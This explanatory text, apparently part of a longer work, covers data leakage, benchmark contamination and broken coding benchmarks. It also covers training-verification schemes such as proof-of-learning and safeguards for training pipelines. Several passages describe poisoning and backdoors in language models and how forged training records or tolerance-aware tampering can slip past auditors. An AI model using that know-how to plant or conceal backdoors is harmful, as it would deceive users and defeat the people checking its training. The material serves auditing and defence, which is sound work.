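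Kapoor and Narayanan call their count of affected papers a lower bound, because fields use different names for the same errors and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. But individual counts can be too high. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of the survey, attributed 62 affected papers to one radiology review, while the 2024 list attributes 16 to the same review. An error also means only that a paper's evidence is weaker than it seemed, which doesn't prove that its conclusion is false.

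### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected several studies themselves. In 2016 Muchlinski and colleagues reported that random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted the outbreak of civil war much better than logistic regression, the method used in the simple spam filter. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher score than a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

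In a study that used a random forest to predict the outbreak of war, more than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there at all. A program filled the gaps by estimating the missing values from the training and test data together, including the column that recorded whether a war had broken out. If a test case was a war, the program could fill in figures for exports or income that resembled those of other wars. The random forest could then partly infer from these figures whether a war had broken out.

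Kapoor and Narayanan reran the original analysis and then repeated it with gaps filled from the training data alone:

| Model | Reported AUC | Same analysis rerun | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Muchlinski and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

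The rerun reproduced the random forest's result almost exactly, although the result was wrong. Muchlinski and colleagues had already revised their code in response to two published critiques, but the critics had not noticed the leak.

The leak helped every model, but it helped the random forest most. The filled-in values for peaceful cases fell within narrow ranges, which a decision tree can single out. Logistic regression can't do this, because its score only rises or only falls as a variable increases.

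Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism in a one-variable simulation where accuracy can be at most 69%. They deleted some of the variable's values and filled the gaps in the same faulty way. Measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, although deleting information should lower it.

The error also spread to two later papers that reused the filled-in dataset. In one of them, the new model's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 after correction, below the 0.79 of a logistic regression from 2003. Of the 12 civil-war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan checked in full, four contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed a clear advantage for complex models. The corrected figures are also imprecise because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor basis for any comparison.

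### Errors in the test itself

Wrong labels in a test set, such as those in the document collection RVL-CDIP, can also make scores misleading, even without leakage. A model that is always right loses points wherever a label is wrong. If the training labels contain the same mistakes, a model that learns to repeat them can score higher than one that is always right.

The program that scores the answers may also be faulty. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a bug in a widely used program for scoring mathematics answers. Because of the bug, the program gave the test's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%.

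Coding benchmarks have had similar problems. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real bugs in public software, and automated tests check each fix. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 tasks that an older model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned.

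Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5 as of September 2026. If those 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The model failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Some of these may have been very hard rather than impossible, and stronger models may be better at guessing what the tests require. The model may also have remembered the original fixes.

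OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict and reject correct fixes, while others are too weak and accept incomplete ones, so the errors can lower or raise a score. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of 100 random tasks, found that weak tests were the most common problem. One task was to add a way to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied an address.

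### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark contamination is a form of leakage in which a model's training data includes test questions or answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this happens. A crawler may collect the benchmark's own files, or it may collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Fine-tuning data may include questions and answers similar to the benchmark's. Developers may also add the test questions to raise their models' scores.

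Investigators who have the training data can search it for strings of words from the test, but this misses reworded copies. Those without the data can check whether the model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to test questions. They can also compare scores on the original questions with scores on reworded or newly written ones. Some test designers include a canary, a unique string that a model could reproduce only if it had trained on their files. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) deletes, rewrites and garbles parts of the questions, and looks for score patterns that genuine ability would not produce.

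The measured effects of contamination vary widely. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that when an earlier team wrote a new counterpart to GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, some models scored up to 8% lower on it than on the original. The gap could come from contamination or from slightly harder questions, so other researchers have deliberately contaminated models to isolate the effect of contamination.

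Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies hardly changed the scores, but about 100 copies raised them to near their maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the training data. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Sampling at a temperature of 1 instead of 0 also removed most of the gains, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution.

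In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) found gains that did survive rewording. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks with four options each, in which the right option depended on an arbitrary fact that the task did not reveal. Singh then fine-tuned two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one copy had seen the fact and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. After paraphrasing, the gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points.

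The two results are compatible. A model may need the original wording to start reciting a long solution it has memorised word for word, but it can use a short fact in a new context once it has learned it. Singh's models were also much larger, at 7 and 31 billion parameters, and learned the facts in fine-tuning. Neither experiment shows how much a typical model gains from ordinary contamination. Singh's tasks were impossible to solve without the hidden fact, while most benchmark questions can be solved by reasoning.

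Contamination may raise scores without changing which model comes first. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 public models on original and on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places.

They first checked their method on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. Training on the test questions widened the gap between original and paraphrased scores by an average of 18.7 points, after subtracting the same gap for a clean model. Training on the legitimate training set left the gap almost unchanged. The method missed models that had trained on the paraphrases, but a comparison with newly written questions detected them. On GSM8K, one contaminated model fell 17 places when the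 questions were paraphrased, so the method can detect a large unfair advantage.

Xiao and Cheng's evidence about rankings is stronger than their evidence about scores. They conclude that contamination among the public models is largely uniform, but their method measures each model against a Llama 2 model that they assume is clean. If that model had also seen the questions, the method would miss the advantage they all share. The 47 models come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 and differ widely in ability. A small advantage is more likely to change the order of today's leading models, whose scores are often close together.

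### Rebuilt test sets

Researchers can also test old models on a new test set built in the same way as the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They drew new images from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested models from about a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

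These drops are too large to be due to chance, because the new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and a margin of error of about one percentage point. One possible cause is that researchers had used the same test images for years to choose between designs, so they may have selected models that suited those particular images. The other possible cause is that the new images differ from the old ones, despite the effort to match them.

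The better models lost fewer points on the new test. If adaptation to the old test were the main cause of the losses, later models should have lost more, since their designers had more chances to tune them. On ImageNet, new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old accuracy, minus 20.2 points, so a one-point improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues also recovered nearly the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of their candidate images. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

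More accurate models lost fewer percentage points on the new images, but their advantage is less clear when measured by error rate. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, almost tripling, while a much weaker model's rose from 14.4% to 26.9%, less than doubling. The better model's smaller loss in points is partly a result of starting close to 100% accuracy. The stable ranking of the models is better evidence against adaptation to the old images, because heavy tuning to them should have moved some models down.

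In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues proposed a statistical reason why the new ImageNet images were harder. Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones by how often paid workers agreed with each label. With only a few workers per image, some ambiguous images got high agreement by chance, so the chosen images were on average harder than their agreement rates suggested. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

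### Underspecification

Two models can score the same on a test and still behave differently in use, even if the test is accurate and its data are clean. This problem is called underspecification, because the training data and the test do not determine which of several rules the model should learn.

Suppose a hospital trains two models to detect pneumonia in X-rays. One relies on shadows on the lungs, and the other on a mark left by the portable scanner, which this hospital uses mainly for its sickest patients. If both signs predict the disease equally well there, both models score 90%, and testing them on more of the hospital's images won't show which would work elsewhere. At a hospital that uses the portable scanner for everybody, the second model is useless because every image has the mark. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a real study in which pneumonia models trained at one hospital did not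 generalize to another because of subtle differences in how the images were made.

The 90% is not inflated if the hospital claims only that the models work on its own patients. If it claims they work everywhere, the test set has a sampling bias, which is leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's broad sense. To find out which rule a model has learned, testers need cases where the two signs point to different diagnoses, such as healthy patients examined with the portable scanner.

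Even two models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently. The credential-stealing agents of Pallakonda and colleagues differed only in seed and had almost the same training losses, but their backdoors varied widely in reliability.

### Answers from an ordinary web crawl

These distinctions are hardest to apply when a model has been trained on test answers that an ordinary web crawl collected. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks and solutions come from public software projects. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce details of at least some of the original fixes, and Google's model reproduced one almost exactly when given only the task's ID.

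If a model's training data include web pages that show how programmers fixed the bugs in a benchmark, its score suffers from leakage when a developer uses it to claim that the model can fix new bugs, because nobody will have published the solutions to those. The data are not corrupt, because the pages record the fixes correctly, and they are not poisoned, because nobody altered them to change a model. They may even make the model a better programmer. Whether training data contaminate a result therefore depends on the model, the test and the claim, and a page that is useful for training can still leak a test's answers.

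If the developer had added the same pages on purpose to climb a leaderboard, that would change who is to blame, but the model would learn the same answers and get the same score. If a rival planted pages with wrong fixes to lower the model's score, the data would be poisoned, and the model might also write worse code for its users.

A model may also look up the answer during the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* procedure prevents this by blocking network access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. Neither measure removes answers the model learned in training.

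Proof that an answer was in a model's training data doesn't establish how much it raised the model's score, because the model might have solved the task anyway. A developer could test the model on similar bugs that programmers fixed after the crawl, but a lower score might only mean that the later bugs are harder, as with the rebuilt image tests. Testing a second model of similar ability, with a crawl that covers both periods, would help separate the two explanations. If the later bugs are simply harder, both models should lose about the same number of points. If the first model loses clearly more, the difference is an estimate of how much the earlier answers raised its score.

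## Telling tampering from ordinary variation

A mail provider that suspects poisoning can retrain its spam filter and compare the two versions. How to interpret the comparison depends on which training conditions stayed the same.

In the first case, the provider reruns the original program on the same 10,000 messages, with the same seed and order of arithmetic. The second filter is bit-for-bit identical to the first and lets the same Veltrine advertisements through. The match rules out a change between the two runs, but not poisoning before the first one.

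In the second case, a university trains the same kind of filter on its own mail. Running both filters on the same messages could expose the poison if the university's mail is clean and the attack affects some of those messages. The filters could also disagree without an attack, because the university's users may want mail that the provider's users consider spam.

In the third case, the provider retrains on what should be the same messages, and the new filter sorts some mail differently. The difference could come from either tampering or ordinary variation. If the provider kept hashes of its messages, it can check whether the messages have changed. An outsider who has only the two filters must judge by how much they differ.

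### What a tolerance lets through

Suppose honest reruns disagree with the original filter on an average of 40 test messages, with a standard deviation of 10, and the counts follow a bell curve. The provider sets a tolerance and investigates any rerun that exceeds it. A false alarm is an honest rerun above the tolerance, and a miss is a tampered rerun at or below it. The table shows the false alarm rate and the miss rates for tampering that adds 10, 20 or 40 disagreements.

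| Tolerance | False alarms | Misses, 10 added | Misses, 20 added | Misses, 40 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 50% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 84% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 98% | 84% | 16% |

A higher tolerance causes fewer false alarms but misses more tampering. An attacker who knows the tolerance can also choose a manipulation whose effect stays below it. A backdoor with a rare trigger adds almost no disagreements on ordinary mail, so a model containing one passes about as often as a rerun without tampering.

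Repeating the training helps if the tampering is in the data, because the provider can train 25 filters on each version of the data. This reduces the standard deviation from 10 for a single filter to 2 for the average. But if somebody tampered with a single training run, there is only one tampered filter to measure. Several methods for verifying training therefore check a run in short stretches, before small differences grow.

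### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a method for settling who owns a model and for checking work done on other people's computers:

1. The trainer saves the model's weights every k steps. The trainer also records the settings and which examples each step used, with hashes of those examples.
2. The verifier loads one set of saved weights and repeats the next k steps with the same examples.
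3. The verifier accepts the stretch if the resulting weights lie within a distance δ of the next saved weights.

To save time, the verifier checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data, because Jia and colleagues expected faked records to contain large jumps.

The tests used image classifiers that trained for 78,000 steps. For the smaller classifier, repeating a single step produced an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and data order raised the error to about 96% of that distance. An auditor who compared only the final weights could therefore hardly tell an honest trainer from one who had trained a different model.

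A year later, many of the same researchers broke the method. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone with a finished model can fake its training record with very little computation. One attack invents a series of saved weights so close together that each differs from the next by less than δ, and it succeeds even if the verifier checks every stretch. Another includes a few large, genuine updates for the verifier to check and invents the rest.

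Making the tolerance proportional to the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time. But Fang and colleagues could not prove this was the best possible rule, because nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training.

A tolerance can also hide which data a trainer used. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defines a forged batch as one that leaves out the disputed examples but produces an update that differs from the original by less than ε. If such a batch of clean examples existed, a trainer who had used a poisoned batch could record the clean one instead, and a verifier with a tolerance of ε would accept it.

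### Checking which data a trainer used

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to make such false records harder to produce. In their protocol, the trainer hashes every training example and combines the hashes with a 32-bit number the trainer chooses to produce the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example changes the whole order. Because the trainer doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches each example, the trainer can't easily design examples to produce a particular update.

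The verifier then computes memorisation scores. For an example d and saved weights W, the score is the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on d. It is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, and then declines. The verifier samples about 1% of the examples from each stretch of training and checks whether their scores peak at the expected checkpoint. It repeats the training only for stretches that look suspicious.

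In tests on GPT-2, these checks exposed records that joined two different runs or contained invented checkpoints. The memorisation test also detected when a trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a stretch of training.

Extra data are harder to find, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. When the researchers added computer code equal to 5% of one stretch of training, the change in the weights was unusually large, and retraining confirmed the difference. That addition was about 25 million tokens, almost 60 times as many as in the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. Those documents would not have filled one of the run's 18,000 batches. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't yet detect small additions, including inserted backdoors.

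### Repeating a run exactly on other hardware

An auditor needs a tolerance because honest runs don't always match exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that an auditor with a different type of processor can do everything correctly and still get different bits.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) solved this problem for three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round each layer's results to 32 bits, which normally removes the small differences between GPUs. This rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs the rounding directions, and the auditor copies them in these cases.

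Both sides also hash the weights at regular intervals and combine the hashes into a Merkle tree, whose top hash depends on all the others. If the top hashes differ, the two sides search down the tree for the first disagreement. With 1,000 saved points, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the disputed stretch of training.

The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer has to log far more values because nobody can predict which ones will need correcting. The log took about 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 96 MB for ResNet-50, an image classifier. At that rate, the classifier's full run of about 78,000 steps would require more than 7 TB.

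A dishonest trainer could falsify some rounding directions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would let the trainer choose among very similar models but not plant an arbitrary backdoor, although they leave a full analysis to future work. The auditor also needs access to the data and weights and must repeat the entire run.

*TAO* (2025) also uses tolerances but sets a separate one for each type of operation in the network. It narrows a dispute down to a single operation. *PoLO* (2025) avoids replay by having the trainer embed a chain of watermarks during training. Its verifier checks the watermarks and the model's accuracy, so poison that affects neither would probably pass.

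### Measured tolerances and signed logs

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) bases its tolerance on measured differences between honest reruns across ten types of GPU. It compares gradients instead of weights, and looks at the whole distribution of differences because a single total can hide a large change to a few parameters. For use against attackers, it triples the measured limits.

They then simulated an attacker who knows the tolerance and manipulates training as much as it allows. The attacker tried to change 100 answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model where the model's first and second choices were nearly tied. The attack succeeded in 86% of cases both without any check and under a simplified version of the memorisation test, but never under the new tolerance. A simplified version of proof-of-learning stopped the attack when the verifier compared weights after every step, but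 failed in all 100 cases when the verifier compared them every 2,000 steps.

Stretches of honest training rarely exceeded the tripled tolerance. The highest failure rate was 1.1%, when Su and colleagues reused one dataset's tolerance on another. But the verifier rejects the whole run if any checked stretch fails, so an audit of 25 stretches at that rate would reject an honest trainer 24% of the time if the errors were independent.

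A verifier that checks only a sample of the training run can also miss tampering. If it replays each stretch with probability p, tampering in m stretches goes undetected with probability (1 − p)^m. One of the recommended settings divides training into stretches of 2,000 steps and replays 5% of them, so tampering within a single stretch goes undetected 95% of the time. Tampering with one stretch may be enough, since Souly and colleagues taught Pythia to switch to German with about four fully poisoned batches, which would fit within one stretch.

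Su and colleagues propose a deposit that the trainer loses if caught cheating. The deposit has to grow with what the trainer could gain by cheating, and for a backdoor, the trainer may be the only one who knows that amount.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the trainer's computer writes a signed log entry for every update. Each entry contains hashes of the data and a fingerprint of the weights, calculated by projecting the weights onto fixed random directions. A change to only a few weights would almost certainly alter the fingerprint, and random replays are meant to catch broader changes. When the training data is open, outsiders can use the log to check whether it included a particular example. A developer could therefore show that a model had not trained on a benchmark's questions. The fast version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the disguised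 program that signs the log, even though it runs on the trainer's own computer.

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | ResNet-50, about 23 million parameters | Storing checkpoints and replaying part of the run |
| Memorisation and seed checks (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | From 1.3% of the training computation |
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million parameters | 1.2–1.4 times the training time for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 times for the auditor |
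| Gradient tolerance (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion parameters, of which most tests trained about 25 million | 14.3% more computation |
| Signed log (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion parameters | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory |

Frontier models are far larger than any of these. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) considers it unrealistic to require most organisations to make a trillion-parameter model fully reproducible, and suggests starting with small models and letting outsiders rebuild only parts of a run.

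### Datasets published as links

An auditor who replays training needs the original data, which a dataset published as a list of links doesn't preserve. An attacker can replace the material at a link after publication, for instance by buying an expired domain. The material can also change without an attack, so later researchers may be unable to rebuild the dataset. Two teams that download the same list in different years may therefore train on different data. If their models differ, the cause could be an attack, ordinary changes to the web or chance in training.

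Publishing a hash of each file lets researchers detect changes, but not tell whether a change was malicious. With the 2018 image dataset that Carlini and colleagues checked, a researcher who insisted on matching hashes in 2023 would have got only a third of the images. Accepting everything still online would have added 1.8 million altered files, most of them probably harmless, with no easy way to pick out a malicious one.

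In the protocol by Choi and colleagues, an auditor can still recalculate the random seed from the hashes alone, but can't replay a batch whose images have disappeared.

An archived copy would solve both problems, but curators often can't distribute one. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI accepts a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Hatta objects that equivalent data will not produce identical weights. Where exact repetition isn't feasible, he would require developers to state the permitted numerical difference and the test for it. This would make the tolerance public, but small manipulations could still pass the test.

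### Verified data can still be poisoned

An honest developer who trains on a poisoned web crawl will pass all of these checks, because the training record is accurate. Verification is designed to catch dishonest trainers rather than outsiders who plant documents on the web. Critics can fairly object that it shows which data a model learned from but not whether the data were sound.

A verified record still makes some investigations possible. If someone later discovers a planted document, the developer can use the record to find which models trained on it, then remove the document and retrain those models. The record also lets filters and human reviewers examine the right dataset.

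Fixing the seed may also block the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described, in which the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. Under Choi and colleagues' protocol, a trainer could try about four billion seeds for a given dataset but could not choose the random numbers freely.

However, the experiments with Phantom Transfer and secret prompts showed that people can have the right dataset and still be unable to find the poison in it. Deciding whether data are sound therefore requires other evidence, such as where the data came from or how the finished model behaves.

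Cryptographic certificates of a model's behaviour have a similar gap. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several certification schemes with formal security guarantees. Most either didn't specify when the developer sees the audit data or assumed that the developer's training data or model could be trusted. A dishonest developer who sees the audit data first can tailor the training data or model to pass the audit. Even the schemes that prevent this certify only the model's results on the chosen test data, not on other inputs of the same kind.

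## Engineering controls, audits and legal duties

The mail provider whose spam filter let the Veltrine advertisements through is now rebuilding its training pipeline, the series of programs that turns users' mail into a filter. Its engineers can't prove that the data are sound, so they are adding simpler controls that each detect a particular kind of change or mistake.

### Tests on incoming mail

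Every night a program imports newly labelled messages and tests them. The simplest tests check that each message has a readable date, some text and one of the two permitted labels. Others compare the latest messages with earlier ones. If users mark 40% of mail as spam and about 830 messages arrive each month, the monthly spam share varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6/830), or 1.7 percentage points. The faulty script that swapped March's labels would raise the share to 60%, almost 12 standard deviations above normal, and the import would stop.

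The spammer's false labels would pass this test. If 300 planted advertisements arrive evenly over a year, they add 25 to each month's mail and lower the share of spam from 40% to 38.8%, a drop of less than one standard deviation. A test on accounts would do better, provided somebody thinks of it before the attack, because hundreds of new accounts that all mark the same advertisement as wanted look suspicious.

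*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, offers a rule of thumb. Slow changes in a system's performance are more likely to come from drift, a natural change in the incoming data over time, while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attacker. The provider's two cases contradict this, because the faulty script caused the abrupt change and the spammer the gradual one. The agencies' own examples of drift include a switch from miles to kilometres, which would also be abrupt. A backdoor with a rare trigger would hardly change performance at all.

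### Fixed versions, hashes and signatures

After the tests, the engineers save the messages as version 1 of the dataset. Nobody may edit it, and any correction goes into version 2. A program computes a hash of version 1 with SHA-256, a standard method that turns any file into a 256-bit number. Changing one letter of the file produces an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The program recomputes the hash before every training run and stops if it has changed.

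The hash also covers the Veltrine advertisements, which were already in the mail when the program computed it, so the check would fail if an engineer altered or deleted them in version 1.

Fixed versions let the provider restore data from before an attack, but they conflict with deletion requests. Under European privacy law, users can often require the provider to erase their messages. After erasure, the hash no longer matches, and nobody can repeat the original training run exactly. The agencies recommend, "where feasible", a database to which people can only add entries, but they accept that owners may need to delete old material.

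An intruder who can replace the dataset may also be able to replace the stored hash, so the engineer in charge signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The agencies advise that whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and that a training run should abort if the database fails its check. A signature identifies who approved the data, but that person may not have examined them. A dishonest employee or someone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

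An access log records who read or changed each file. If every entry includes a hash of the one before it, an intruder can't remove an entry without breaking the chain of hashes. The log would help the provider trace an employee who had inserted messages directly into storage, but it would show nothing unusual about the spammer, whose accounts clicked the same button as everyone else.

### Software, seeds and the sealed test set

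The engineers also pin their software by listing the exact version of every library and, ideally, its hash. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version could receive the attacker's package instead of the real one. An installer that checked hashes would have rejected it. Pinning also stops a library update from changing the filter's results unnoticed, but it preserves any bug or security flaw in the chosen version.

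Storing the random seed helps engineers repeat a training run exactly, but the repeated run will also reproduce any data leakage or lucky random draw in the original.

The test messages go to a separate server that the training team can't read, which keeps them out of training. The team submits a finished filter, and the server returns a score and logs the request. The log makes it hard for the team to try twenty versions and publish only the best, because it will show all twenty requests.

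Sealing the test set doesn't correct its labels, so any planted advertisements among the test messages would still be labeled as wanted. The provider can avoid this by having its own staff label the test messages without seeing the users' clicks. Spammers also change their methods, so a sealed test set will resemble incoming mail less and less.

### Signed models and bills of materials

The engineers also sign the finished filter. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed why users of downloaded models need such signatures. It edited an open language model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it under the name of the original developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. Checking for EleutherAI's signature would have exposed the copy. But an impostor can sign a model too, so the check helps only if users know whose key to expect. A signature is valid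 even if the model already had a backdoor when its developer signed it, and only tests such as backdoor scanners have a chance of finding the backdoor.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so its owner can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) extended the idea to AI systems. According to SecurityWeek, the list for an AI system should have seven groups of entries, including models, infrastructure, security properties and dataset properties. These are in addition to the entries for ordinary software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published jointly with agencies from more than a dozen countries, sets a separate minimum for those.

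If the provider later discovers the Veltrine advertisements in version 1, its bills of materials will show which filters were trained on that version, including any it has sold to other companies. The bills don't reveal poison that nobody has found, and their accuracy depends on the people or programs that fill them in.

### Datasheets and checklists

An outsider judging the filter also needs to know how the data came about. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet covers the dataset's purpose, contents, collection and cleaning methods, suitable uses and maintainer. A datasheet for the provider's mail would state that the labels come from clicks by anyone with an account. A careful reader could infer that a spammer can set labels, but not whether one has.

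In their survey of leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed model info sheets, in which researchers must argue that they kept training and test data apart, that every feature is legitimate and that the test set represents the population they make claims about. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that readers can't verify the answers without the code and data.

A group of 19 researchers from several fields developed the broader REFORMS checklist. *REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, lists 32 items in eight modules, from a study's aims to the limits of its findings. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* illustrates the need for the checklist with a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. News outlets reported the claim before the checklist's designers found that leakage had produced the result.

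The civil-war study with the filled-in data is a good test case for REFORMS. Under one item, researchers report the percentage of missing data in each class, which would have exposed how incomplete the test set was. Under two others, they list every transformation of the raw data and justify their claim that the preparation used only training data. A team that answered all three carefully would probably have found the leak, though if it believed its procedure was sound, it might simply have said so.

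REFORMS has no item about deliberate tampering. The closest item covers how researchers dealt with impossible or corrupt samples. Kapoor and colleagues don't insist on every item. They point out that authors may be unable to provide a script that reproduces all the results if their study used private data or a university's computing cluster, and they let authors and referees decide which items are relevant.

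### Whether documentation helps

There is some evidence that checklists and similar rules increase disclosure, but little that they make results more reliable. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist, asked authors to share their code, and ran a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. About 75% of accepted papers came with code that year, up from less than 50% the year before. Sharing code was already becoming more common, so the programme may not account for all of the increase. About a third of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful.

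Voluntary documentation is most complete for popular datasets. In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the descriptions had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% for datasets that nobody had downloaded. An attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset can also fill in every section.

AI Snake Oil cites evidence that reporting standards improved the quality of studies in other fields, but gives none for the REFORMS checklist. The checklist's designers say it is far from enough to fix the problems of science that uses machine learning.

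### Changing an experiment to see whether anything notices

Research software often comes with automated tests or example scripts for checking that it works. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, examined whether such checks detect a change to the experiment itself. The method, mutation testing, deliberately changes a program and runs the existing checks to see whether they fail.

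Shulepov made one of four changes in each case:

- raising the random seed by one;
- raising the number of parts in cross-validation by one;
- removing an instruction that keeps the proportions of the classes equal in the training and test sets;
- allowing newer versions of a library that the project had pinned.

He chose 39 combinations of project and change, and the check to run for each, before seeing any results. Only 13 worked at first, because libraries had disappeared or become incompatible. Limited repairs that didn't alter the source code raised this to 24. In one of the 24, the change had no effect because the installed library was the same version as before.

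The checks detected two of the remaining 23 changes (8.7%), both among the four changes to library versions. The other 19 changes, which were to the seed, data split or number of parts, all passed the checks.

This figure is imprecise. Even in a random sample, two out of 23 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 28%. The sample was not random, because Shulepov selected projects that suited the method. Also, many of the checks were example scripts that pass if they run to the end. A newer library can make such a script crash, but a new seed normally cannot. He stresses that a missed change does not make a project irreproducible.

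It can even be reasonable for a check to miss a new random seed, since a sound conclusion should hold when the seed changes. The checks missed every change to how the data were divided, which is more worrying because the division determines what the test measures. Hashing each project's code and list of libraries would have flagged all 23 changes with almost no extra work, although it would also flag a corrected typo.

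The old projects were difficult to run, and 15 of the 39 cases still could not be tested after repairs. Publishing the code and a list of exact software versions isn't enough if other people can no longer install those versions, so a team that wants its work to remain reproducible also has to archive the software.

### What outside audits have found

Audits have found frequent errors in the basic records of widely used datasets. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets for fine-tuning back to their origins. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of them, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. These errors matter for security as well as copyright, because a developer who doesn't know where a dataset came from can't tell who could have altered it.

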